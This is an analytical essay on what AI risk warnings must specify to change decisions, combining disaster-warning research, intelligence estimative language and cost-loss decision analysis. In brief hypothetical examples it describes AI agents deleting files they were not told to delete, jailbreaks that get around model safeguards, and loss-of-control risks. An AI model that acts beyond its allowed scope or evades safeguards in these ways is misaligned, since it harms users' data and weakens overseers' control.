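# What an AI risk warning must specify to change decisions

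## What counts as an actionable warning

A risk warning is a message that a harm may come, sent to someone who could reduce it. Weather services issue warnings about storms, manufacturers print them on products, and intelligence officers deliver them to ministers. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are newer. Researchers, campaigners and AI developers publish them about harms ranging from fraud and cyberattacks to a loss of human control over the technology. Some of these warnings change what a company or government does, while others only raise concern. Researchers who study disasters, public health and national security have long asked why people act on one warning and ignore another. Part of the answer is the message's content: the hazard, who should act, what they should do, by when, and on what evidence.

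The messages "flooding is a growing danger" and "leave Mill Street by 6 pm; the bridge will close" may both be true of the same river. The first contains no request, so a resident can agree with it for years and change nothing without having refused anyone. A resident who reads the second and stays at home has made a choice. The second message has a deadline and an addressee, meaning the person or body the warner wants to act, which here is whoever is on Mill Street. It also has guidance, the part of a warning about what to do and why it will help. *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics* (Sutton, Fischer and Wood, 2021) counts both the instruction and the reason it works as guidance, and here the reason is that the bridge will close.

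Actionability is the degree to which a warning tells an identifiable reader what to do, so that the reader can do it or refuse. Emergency researchers want a public alert to give the hazard, place, time, guidance and source. The Mill Street message doesn't mention the flood or who sent the message, and some residents will look for both facts before they leave. A model wildfire alert on PreventionWeb is more actionable because it tells readers to go south on one named highway and avoid another road that fire has already blocked. The vaguer flood message could still be useful to a county engineer with a budget for embankments, who might act on "a growing danger" if it came with some figures. Actionability depends on the reader as well as the text, and it is separate from whether the warning is true or important.

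Definitions from intelligence work are stricter about who must receive the warning. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), which draws on the warning literature and consultations with practitioners, defines a warning as an explicit communication meant to persuade decision-makers of a threat and prompt an informed decision. The recipient has to know that it is a warning, and the warner has to direct it to the person or office with the authority to act. Proctor complains that many warnings reach leaders indirectly, on slides or in routine reports, while the analyst hopes somebody notices. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016), which covers warnings to Western governments about wars and mass atrocities, also separates signs of trouble from actual warnings. By that standard, a test result showing that an AI model can break into a computer network is only a sign until someone presents it to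 a person who could act on it.

These writers disagree about whether a warning must also recommend something. Gaub (2021), in *How to get better at making warnings*, faults the experts who had predicted a pandemic for advising little beyond taking the risk seriously, and wants every warning to include a proposed solution. This is a practitioner's opinion, and Gaub did not measure the effect. Proctor sets a lower bar. Because intelligence analysts try to stay neutral on policy, the minimum success is a distinct decision point, when the recipient has to choose. Meyer and Otto advise organisations that cannot offer credible prescriptions to concentrate on good reporting and protect their credibility. A warner can take a middle course by naming the decision, the person who holds it and the deadline, without recommending a choice.

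### From receiving to acting

In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings and people's responses to them. From these studies they drew the sequence now called the Warning-Response Model, whose stages are receiving, understanding, believing, personalizing, deciding and acting.

Some people don't receive a warning because they are out of range of the siren or have stopped listening to the television. Mileti and Sorensen use "understanding" to mean whatever sense the reader makes of the words, right or wrong. One resident pictures a flood as a wall of water, another as ankle-deep runoff, and some people take a 50% chance to mean near certainty while others take it to mean the event is unlikely. Believing means accepting that the warning is real and its contents are accurate. Personalizing means concluding that the risk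 concerns oneself or one's family. A man on Mill Street may believe that the river will rise and still think that his own house stands high enough. People also don't always act as soon as they decide to, as when a family resolves to leave and then spends an hour looking for the cat.

The order is loose, and Mileti and Sorensen allow that people skip stages. They give the hypothetical example of a teenager who evacuates to miss school. Someone can also go through nearly all the stages and still refuse to act. Before Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980, a lodge owner named Harry Truman received the warnings, believed the volcano would erupt, and stayed.

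Most people who receive a warning check it before they act. They ring relatives, look to see whether the neighbours are packing, and turn on the news. This search for confirmation and more information is called milling, and it is the usual source of delay. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes it as a constant of human behaviour, whatever the hazard, the source or the technology that carries the alert. After milling, households take more time to gather the family and prepare to leave. Fuller messages seem to shorten the checking. In the experiments reported in *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017), people who read longer warnings were less inclined to seek confirmation than people who read shorter ones, though the experiments measured intentions rather than behaviour.

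In 1990 Mileti and Sorensen offered the full chain of causes as a hypothesis, because no single study had measured all of its parts together. Later experiments have tested parts of it. In *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Sutton (2025) reports an experiment in which 973 New Yorkers each read a phone alert about one of five hazards, including a blackout and a chemical release. Some alerts followed existing practice, complete or incomplete, and others used wording from a library of standard phrases that Sutton's team had built. The standard phrases improved understanding, belief and self-efficacy (readers' confidence that they could carry out the action), but made no difference to personalizing, deciding or searching for information. A second experiment, with 1,676 people in five other cities, also favoured the standard phrases. The lack of effect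 on information-seeking seems at odds with the result of Wood and colleagues, although the New York alerts that Sutton reproduces are all about the same length. On this evidence, better wording improves the early stages more reliably than the late ones, though the readers were in no danger when they answered.

### A scale of results

How well a warning has worked depends on which stage of the response one looks at. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who study warnings to governments about violent conflict abroad, distinguish between policy-makers paying more attention, changing their attitudes, and mobilising to prevent or limit the harm. AI warnings need a slightly finer scale, because companies and governments can announce an intention long before they act on it.

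| Result | On Mill Street | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Residents read the alert | Executives read the warning, or newspapers report it |
| A place on the agenda | A family sits down to discuss leaving | The board schedules a discussion of the risk |
| A promise | They tell a neighbour they will go by 6 pm | The company commits itself in public to a particular test before release |
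| A changed decision | They drive away | It postpones a release it had planned |
| Less harm | The street is empty when the water comes | Fewer people suffer the harm than otherwise would have |

People most often cite the numbers of signatures and headlines for an AI warning, but these bear only on the first two rows. A headline shows that an editor thought readers would be interested, and a signature shows that one more person endorses the wording. Most signatories do not make the decision in question. Enough signatures and headlines may put a subject on a minister's agenda, but they don't record any commitment by the addressee to act. Some signatories, such as the head of an AI company, do make the decision. Even then, the signature amounts to a promise only if the text names an act, because nobody can later check whether a person has kept to a general expression of concern.

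The fourth row, a changed decision, is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that the addressee would otherwise have decided differently. Companies delay products for many reasons, so a delay that follows a warning is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger if the company gave the warning as its reason, or if an earlier plan survives to compare with what happened. The rows are not strictly sequential, because a private word to the right engineer can change a decision without any publicity.

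If a company examines a warning and decides on good grounds to carry on, the warning has still succeeded by Proctor's test, because it got a place on the agenda. Sutton, Kuligowski and colleagues argue similarly in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Disaster Warning Messages* that researchers should ask how well people understood and decided, and not only whether they meant to comply. During Hurricane Hugo in 1989, for example, thousands of people evacuated, thousands sheltered at home and thousands did nothing. Few people died, and in Mileti and Sorensen's account most did the right thing for where they were, which a count of evacuees would not have shown.

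### Statements, letters and system cards

Public warnings about AI come mostly in three kinds of document, each with different authors and a different decision within reach.

A short statement is a sentence or paragraph that a nonprofit or a group of researchers drafts and many prominent people sign. The best known, from 2023, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The readers of such statements are the press, the public and politicians in general. Drafters keep the text short so that people who disagree about remedies can still sign, which means it seldom contains a remedy. It could affect only early decisions, such as whether a parliament holds hearings or a ministry assigns staff to the subject.

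An open letter is longer and usually makes a request. Campaign groups, academics or a company's own employees write it to a company, a government or "all AI labs", knowing that the public will read it too. It could affect a particular decision, such as whether to pause a project, pass a bill or change a company policy. It can press for that decision more firmly when it is addressed to a body that can answer than when it is addressed to "all AI labs", which have no shared office or chief executive.

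A system card is a developer's report on an AI model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company's staff write it, sometimes with outside testers, for customers, researchers, regulators and journalists. The test results can affect the decision to release the model while they are still internal, but the card normally appears with the model, after the company has made that decision. Readers outside the company can still decide whether to buy the model, what extra controls to add, or whether to open an inquiry. But the University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* argues that issuing a warning transfers some responsibility to its recipients, who may come to see it as a way of deflecting blame. For example, a customer who reads in a system card that a model sometimes deletes files becomes partly responsible for dealing with that risk.

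### Households and institutions

Most of the evidence for the Warning-Response Model comes from people protecting themselves. On Mill Street, the reader of the warning is the person in danger, and anyone with a car can follow the guidance. But an AI company that receives a warning is often the source of the hazard, and most of the people who would suffer are elsewhere. For its executives, personalizing the risk means accepting that their own next model is dangerous, which they may not do even if they readily accept that AI in general is.

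Mayors, sheriffs and company managers are a closer match than householders, because they receive warnings from scientists or engineers and must decide on other people's behalf whether to do something expensive. Mileti and Sorensen collected cases of what goes wrong. At Buffalo Creek in West Virginia, a mining company had created a reservoir behind a slag heap but did not see raising the alarm as its job. When the dam failed, officials who could have warned the valley were not told in time. Before Mount St. Helens erupted, the US Forest Service wanted to clear land that a lumber company was harvesting. The two disputed who had the authority to order this and settled on compromises. The volcano happened to erupt on a Sunday, when no one was logging. Officials also moved the evacuation boundaries there, partly so that two counties could split the cost of staffing roadblocks.

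Liability can encourage warnings or discourage them. A jury awarded $16.2 million in punitive damages to 65 residents whom nobody had warned about a dioxin spill. Yet when scientists predicted an earthquake near San Diego, California issued no warning, partly because of confusion over who would be liable for one. These case histories show where an institution can stall but not how often, and Mileti and Sorensen acknowledge that research on warning organisations had produced only a few analytical studies alongside several dozen anecdotal ones.

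Procedure adds to the time a response takes. Proctor notes that a decision-maker can take some responses alone and immediately, with existing resources, while others need consensus, a budget or a new plan. Two hours' notice is enough for a family but too short for a legislature to act on. Institutions also mill, through legal review, a second round of tests or a committee. Better wording will only partly reduce this delay, because some of the checking is compulsory.

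A company with rivals can understand a warning, believe it and accept that it applies to its own product, yet still be unable to protect the public alone. If it withholds a risky model, it bears the whole loss, and the public may be no safer if a competitor releases a similar one the following month. A family on Mill Street does not have this problem, because leaving makes it safer whether or not the neighbours go.

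## When a warning should change a decision

A reader can fully believe a warning and still be right to ignore it, because precautions cost money, the harm may never come, and some precautions barely help. In the twentieth century, meteorologists developed the cost-loss rule to weigh these factors for people such as fruit growers, who must decide whether to protect an orchard on a night that might bring frost. The rule gives the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its price. It also applies, within limits, to a company deciding whether to release an AI model.

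### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protecting the orchard costs C whether or not frost comes, and frost destroys fruit worth L if the orchard is unprotected. If the probability of frost is p, a grower who does nothing loses pL on average, so protecting is cheaper when p is greater than C/L. In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks credits Thompson (1950) with first posing the problem this way. Gringorten derived an equivalent model the same year, and Ångström and Bilham had each published something similar in 1922 for forecasts without probabilities. In *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, Carter (1972) cites Thompson and Brier (1955) for the proof that the rule gives the best long-run results when the same decision recurs.

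The weather version assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. Precautions against AI risks seldom do, so the rule needs another term, e, for the fraction of the loss that the action averts. Someone who acts pays C and still expects to lose (1 − e)pL, while someone who does nothing expects to lose pL. Acting is cheaper when

p > C/(eL)

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio, the cost of the action divided by the loss it would avert.

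A hypothetical AI company is about to release a model that criminals might use to break into banks. Delaying the release to add safeguards would cost $20 million. The break-ins would cost $1 billion, and the delay would avert only 60% of that because some attackers would get around the safeguards. This example assumes for now that the company would have to pay for all the damage. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above a threshold of 20/(0.6 × 1,000), or 3.3%. At a 2% chance, the delay would save $12 million on average, which is less than it costs, while at 5% it would save $30 million, which is more.

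Real thresholds are often low, like the 3.3% here. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of 2–5% for orchards and 12.5% for gritting winter roads, so a highway authority should send out the gritters when there is a one-in-eight chance of ice. Most precautions taken at such odds turn out to be unnecessary. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the same calculation to the fable. Responding to an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. He would be right to do so even if as many as nine in ten of his alarms were false, at least while the villagers still believed him.

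### From the warning to a probability

The p in the rule is the probability of harm after the reader has taken the warning into account. The reader can calculate it with Bayes' rule from the probability before the warning, the hit rate (how often the warner raises the alarm when harm is coming) and the false-alarm rate (how often the warner raises it when harm isn't coming).

Say the company starts with a 1% chance of harm, and an outside tester then warns that the model is dangerous. The tester's method flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, ten would be dangerous and the tester would flag eight of them. The tester would also flag 99 of the 990 harmless models. That makes 107 warnings, of which eight are correct:

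p = 8/(8 + 99) ≈ 7.5%

This is above 3.3%, so the company should delay, even though the model is probably harmless. If the method flagged half of all harmless models, there would be 495 false alarms alongside the same eight correct warnings, and p would be 1.6%, so the company should release the model. The two warnings could be identical, and a company that doesn't know the false-alarm rate can't tell which one it has received.

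Whether a warning justifies delay also depends on how much of the loss the delay would avert. If it averted only 20%, the threshold would rise to 10%, and even the better tester's warning would not be enough.

So the company needs to know how likely the harm is, how large the loss would be, what the action costs, how much of the loss it would prevent, and how reliable the warning is. No single person is likely to know all five. An outside tester can measure a false-alarm rate but has to guess what a month's delay would cost the company. The company's finance department could work that out in an afternoon.

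Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% if AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti puts the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Because that figure already accounts for the probability of an epidemic, a government can compare it directly with the cost of a precaution. A precaution that halved the added harm would be worth up to $50 billion a year.

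Estimates of e also exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. That implies an e of about two-thirds, though this rests on experts' judgement of a hypothetical situation and has not been measured.

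The same experts put the baseline risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of them did not expect a model to do this before 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, so the median expert's 1.5% estimate was the one to use.

### Warnings that change nothing

In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves a decision. In the invented example, without a test the company releases all 1,000 models, ten cause harm, and the average loss is $10 million per model. With the better test, the company delays the 107 flagged models at $20 million each. It still loses $400 million on each of the eight dangerous models among them, and the full $1 billion on each of the two the test missed. The average loss falls to about $7.3 million per model, so the company should pay no more than about $2.7 million per model for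 the test.

The test that flags half of all harmless models is worth nothing here, because the company would release the model whatever the result. The better test is also worth nothing if delay prevents only 20% of the loss. A warning, however alarming, has no decision value unless it moves someone across the threshold for acting differently. Wilks makes the same point about weather forecasts, which have economic value only if they sometimes lead users to act differently than they otherwise would.

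Sometimes only a reassuring result would change the decision. A company that began with a 5% estimate would already be planning to delay, so a warning that raised the estimate to 30% would not change its plan. A clean result from the better test would lower the estimate to 1.2%, and the company could then release the model.

A warning too weak to justify an expensive action may still justify a cheap one. When p is 1.6%, the company should not spend $20 million on a delay, but it could commission a second test. If that test also had an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first test's, a second alarm would raise p to about 11%, well above the threshold. The second test would be worth up to $5.4 million. The value of a warning therefore depends on which actions the reader is considering, and a warner can make a weak warning useful by suggesting a cheaper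 one.

Readers also differ in their thresholds. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead and found that users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 gained up to 40% of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have given them, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. Wilks calculates that some users do worse by always following yes-or-no forecasts than by ignoring them, because the forecaster has in effect chosen their threshold. The warning "This model is too dangerous to use" has the same drawback. A bank and a hobbyist may reasonably have different thresholds, and a probability lets each apply their own.

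The reader must also be able to act on the warning. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm whose evaluators produced findings about its AI agents every two weeks for five months, while the firm changed the live system only three times. This suggests that the firm had plenty of information but too little capacity to make repairs, although it may instead have bundled many changes into each update.

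Research on AI forecasting sometimes uses "value of information" more loosely, to mean how much an answer would change people's beliefs. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters to find questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. Eight forecasters then estimated how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But an answer could change a forecast substantially and still leave a company or minister on the same side of the threshold.

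### Catastrophes and competitors

For many of the worst AI risks, nobody has a reliable probability. This matters less when every serious estimate falls on the same side of the threshold for acting. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a reference probability of 75% for an AI catastrophe and also tries 25%. A decision-maker with a threshold of 3.3% should act on either figure. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk of a lone-wolf epidemic, 0.15% to 13%, would fall on both sides of that threshold, so the uncertainty could change the decision. It makes sense to work out the threshold first, since it may settle the decision before anyone has agreed on a probability.

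When it doesn't, the choice depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Carter describes a cautious strategy in which businesses with too little capital to survive a run of losses allow for the uncertainty in the forecast and protect more often than the basic rule would require. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reviews work by some economists who argue for strong precautions when the probability of catastrophe is deeply uncertain. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the opposite worry, that a regulator might greatly overestimate the probability or severity of a disaster and so hold back AI. The benefits that people would miss while AI was held back belong in the rule's C.

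The value of e can be just as uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines proposals to slow the development of the most advanced AI. A short delay makes AI much safer if safety research is productive, but the same improvement can take years if the research is weak. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which makes e a little under half. Nobody has observed such a pause, so anyone campaigning for one has to justify their estimate of e as well as p.

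Irreversible losses are harder to fit into the rule. A highway authority can average its costs over many winters, but a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to benefit from earlier savings. Economists try to handle this by replacing dollars with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. In slides on AI and economic growth, Jones (2025) weighs much faster growth against a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. Under one standard assumption about how people value extra income, the acceptable risk is 33%. For more risk-averse people it is 2% or less, because they gain little from more income. It rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates. Two people could therefore fully accept the same warning and still disagree about what to do, and better evidence about p would not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

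Irreversibility can also justify delay below the usual threshold. A company that waits can still release the model next month, but it cannot recall one that users have already downloaded. If the wait is likely to reveal whether the danger is real, it has a further benefit that C/(eL) does not include.

In the example so far, the company pays for all the damage. If it paid for only a tenth, and banks and their customers paid for the rest, delay would save the company at most $60 million, and its own threshold would be 33%. At a 7.5% chance of harm, the company would then have no financial reason to delay, although the public would gain if it did. A regulator could act on the public's threshold of 3.3%. Making the company liable for the whole loss would lower the company's threshold to 3.3%.

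Competition reduces e. If a rival's release cut e from 60% to 20%, the threshold would again be 10%. Each company that receives the 7.5% warning could then reasonably go ahead, even if a joint delay would have left all of them better off.

Tan reaches a bleaker result with a model of two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both developers equally, whoever caused it. When a developer compares going first with going second, the harm from the catastrophe is the same in both cases and cancels out, leaving only the prize. A warning that the catastrophe would be ten times worse therefore gives neither developer a reason to wait.

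This depends on strong assumptions, above all that finishing second is worth almost nothing and that waiting does not protect a developer from its rival's mistakes. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose work Tan discusses, model the choice before a race has begun. They find that mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's gains. Tan acknowledges that nobody could enforce liability after an extinction, but the prospect of liability might still deter a developer beforehand. In the bank example, if the rivals agreed to delay together, e would return to 60% and the 7.5% warning would again be enough to act on.

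## Describing the hazard, its likelihood and its timing

A reader can't apply the cost-loss rule without some idea of what might happen, to whom and how soon. Writers of emergency alerts must fit those facts into a few lines, often within minutes, and researchers have studied the results for decades. Much of the researchers' advice also suits AI warnings, though it needs some adapting because an AI model has no mapped danger area comparable to a floodplain.

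### Five contents and five features of style

Mileti and Sorensen wanted every public warning to contain a source, a hazard, a location, guidance and a time. They thought a warning that a dam may break should also describe the water, perhaps as a wall 20 feet high moving at 40 miles an hour, so that people can picture it. "High ground" is too vague, so the writer might define it as ground higher than the top of City Hall. A tsunami warning should give the earliest time the wave could strike and a slightly earlier time by which everyone should be north of the highway. They preferred the source to be a mixed group, such as a mayor who has just conferred with local scientists and the Red Cross. Mileti later added the hazard's consequences for people, so current lists usually pair the hazard with its impact.

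They also recommended that warnings be specific, consistent, clear, accurate and certain. For clarity, they suggested replacing "a possible transient excursion of the reactor" with a plain sentence about radiation escaping through a hole. Even small errors matter, since a resident who sees Broad Street misspelt as "Board" may wonder what else is wrong. Officials can change their minds and still be consistent if they repeat the last message and then explain what has changed and why.

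Mileti and Sorensen's advice to be certain can apply to AI warnings even though experts disagree about AI, because they meant certainty about what is known and what the warner has decided. In their example, officials admit that they cannot tell whether there is a bomb in a skyscraper, and announce that they are evacuating it anyway. FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, tells writers to describe both the known and the unknown in certain terms, and to state the likelihood simply whenever it is below 100%. An AI company could similarly write, "We do not know whether criminals can get past this model's safeguards. We will withhold it until outside testers have tried for a month."

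### What writers leave out

*A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,080 American phone alerts and found that most lacked at least one of the five kinds of content. In the 1,284 wildfire alerts studied in *Ember Alerts* (Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues, 2023), the source, consequences and timing were missing more often than the location or guidance. Alerts about missing people are worse, with Sutton reporting that 98% omit something crucial, such as who is missing or what to do if you find them.

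Lack of space explains some of this, because phone alerts could hold only 90 characters until 2019, when the limit rose to 360. Lack of time explains more, because an official with a fire approaching has to write the message while doing several other jobs. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) is the library of standard phrases that Sutton's team later tested in New York. To build it, the team extracted 372 statements of protective action, covering 91 hazards, from 470 message templates used in eight US metropolitan areas. They discarded hazards unsuited to phone alerts, asked specialists in each remaining hazard to check the facts, and asked communication specialists to check the wording. The lexicon now has 112 protective-action statements for 48 hazards, and an official chooses the hazard and fills in the blanks. An AI company could prepare similar templates for the theft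 of a model or the failure of a safeguard, since it can foresee both.

In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026) investigated which omissions from a warning matter most. Their experiment crossed two hazards, a wildfire and a chemical release, with seven message conditions. They compared a complete control message with messages that lacked the source, the hazard's name and impact, the location, the time or the guidance. They measured understanding, belief, personalizing, deciding, self-efficacy, response efficacy (the belief that the action will work), information-seeking and trust in the organisation. Different omissions affected different outcomes, and the effects depended on the hazard.

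The ranking of the five contents therefore differs even between two hazards that both call for fast action by households, so it would be rash to apply either ranking to AI and decide, for instance, that a missing date matters half as much as a missing location. Familiarity may explain part of the difference. Most people know what a wildfire does and can often see the smoke, but few know what a particular chemical would do to them. If that guess is right, the description of the hazard matters especially in AI warnings, because most readers have no picture of what "loss of control" would involve. Institutions, unlike households, can write back and ask for whatever is missing, but each request adds another round of milling.

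### Where an AI hazard is

A flood warning can name the streets that will flood, but an AI model in one data centre can cause harm in any country. In place of a location, an AI warning can describe which systems are dangerous, in which uses, and to which people.

A warning must specify the system, including its version and the state of its safeguards, because a model that refuses a request in its public form may carry out the same request in a test version. It must also specify the use, because a model that drafts letters poses a smaller risk than the same model with the passwords to a company's servers. Finally, it must identify the people at risk, who may not be users, since a bank's customers can lose their savings because of a model they have never heard of.

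The warning "AI agents can delete your files" has no location in this sense. A developer might instead write (with invented figures here) that version 4 of its office agent, when running with administrator rights on a shared drive, deleted files it had not been told to delete in three of 200 test runs, and that agents with read-only access cannot do this. An office manager could check those settings in five minutes. In an experiment by Sutton and colleagues (2018), tsunami messages with more specific text about location, risk and action also did better.

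The clause about read-only access follows another of Mileti and Sorensen's recommendations, to tell people outside the danger zone that they are safe and why. Most people who hear a typical warning are not at risk. If they have to guess whether an AI warning applies to them, some will take precautions they don't need, and others will learn to ignore the sender.

### What the hazard will do

PreventionWeb advises forecasters to shift from describing the weather to describing its effects. In its weak example, forecasters announce a flood warning and tell people to seek higher ground. In the improved version, they explain that the water may trap vehicles and make roads impassable downtown and around Lake Street. Forecasters call these impact-based warnings.

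The best-known test of the idea only partly supported it. Potter and colleagues (2018) showed New Zealanders hypothetical severe-weather warnings. Impact-based warnings raised people's sense of threat and their understanding of the consequences, but did little to increase their intention to protect themselves. Sutton's standard phrases produced similar results in New York. A description of impact helps a reader estimate the loss in the cost-loss rule, but it doesn't lower the cost of the precaution or make it more effective.

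Specialists tend to report what their instruments measure. Mileti and Sorensen describe earth scientists who give officials projections of lava movement based on harmonic tremors, when the officials want to know where the lava will go, how long it will take and what it will destroy. AI testers tend to do the same with benchmark scores. Suppose a model's score on a hacking test rises from 60% to 80%. A hospital manager can't tell from this whether the hospital's own network has become less safe, because the score describes only the model.

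### How likely is "may"?

The hurricane entry in the *Warning Lexicon* has a blank for the writer to fill with "may" or "will". This crude choice works fairly well for urgent phone alerts because FEMA's original guidelines reserved those alerts for events that officials had observed or thought at least 50% likely, so "may" seldom refers to a remote chance. AI warnings have no such minimum, and "AI may help criminals break into banks" would be true at 1% and at 90%. A 50% minimum would be too high for AI warnings, since the hypothetical company with a threshold of 3.3% should delay its release at far lower odds.

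A phrase describing likelihood can mean different odds to different people, even those who approved it. In 1951, an official American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. The official was startled to hear about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, because the department had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

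Kent proposed a fixed scale in which "almost certain" meant about 93% and "probable" about 75%, each with a margin on either side. British intelligence assessments now use a similar scale, in which "highly likely" means 80–90% and "unlikely" means 25–35%. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges AI "unlikely" to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If the assessment follows this scale, readers who know it can convert both judgements into rough probabilities.

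In November 2026, Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, but that phrase does not allow such a conversion. If Horne's audience disagreed as widely as Kent's colleagues, some would have understood 20% and others 80%. A firm with a threshold of 3.3% should act on either reading. A firm with a threshold of 33% would act only on the higher one, and its directors might argue about the warning without noticing that they had different numbers in mind.

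Horne's warning was also vague about timing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expected the rise "in the coming months", and that in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had said AI would transform cyberattack and defence in months, not years. Officials pointed to the large number of software flaws that vendors were finding and fixing, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. A firm deciding whether to bring forward next year's security spending would want to know whether "months" means three or 18. Without a date, if the spring passes with no rise in attacks, nobody will be able to tell whether the warning was wrong or just early.

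AI hazards also involve several dates that are easy to confuse. A model may be able to carry out an attack today, but criminals may not get a comparable model until next year, and the damage may come later still. A warning that a danger is "here now" could refer to any of these three dates.

According to PreventionWeb, a warning should say when the threat ends as well as when it starts. The end is harder to specify for AI, but a company can at least announce that it has fixed a flaw and that customers may resume what they were doing. In experiments that Sutton summarises, a complete all-clear message made people less inclined to search for more information and better able to decide what to do, and sending one improved the organisation's credibility.

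### The MIT survey of experts

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by surveying 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk (MIT Sloan, 2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results. The researchers ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, in which experts made estimates, saw how the group answered, and revised. Revision usually narrows the range of answers, though some of the agreement may come from deference to the group.

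The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage, for instance to democracy. If things carried on as usual, the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause one between 2025 and 2030. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. All 24 stayed above 5%.

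A ministry that can afford five research programmes could use this list to choose them. It could also attempt the cost-loss calculation. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion over the period, so a policy that averted half of it would be worth up to $5 billion. The ministry could also get some idea from the estimates of how much precautions would help. If a risk began at 10% and stayed above 5% with precautions, they reduced it by less than half. But the experts judged a bundle of unpriced measures, so the ministry would have to find the cost of any particular policy elsewhere.

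The definition of catastrophe causes more trouble because it combines losses of very different sizes. It would cover both Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and an event that kills a million people. Righetti's estimates for epidemics imply a value of about $8 million per death, so a million deaths would equal a loss of more than $8 trillion, over 80 times the financial threshold. A policy worth $5 billion if the catastrophe only just met that threshold would be worth more than $400 billion if it killed a million people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how the experts spread their probabilities across levels of severity, which readers can use, with some effort, to narrow this range.

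Most people saw the survey in shorter versions. The University of Queensland's announcement (2026) reduced the 24 estimates to a probability of "at least" 10% for catastrophic outcomes from AI as a whole, which is correct but tells the reader very little. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they all described the same event. The actual probability is presumably between these figures, since competition between companies, for example, could contribute to several of the other risks.

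Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that could cost millions of lives. Readers would not guess from this that a purely financial loss could count. Another Axios article, which MIT News quotes, gave 12% for dangerous capabilities and another 12% for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, both with mitigation. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* opened with "a very real risk", the kind of phrase that Kent had wanted to replace, before giving the experts' figures. Yet Semafor fitted the number of experts, the 10% figure, the definition and the date into one sentence, so the need to be brief does not explain the vaguer wording elsewhere.

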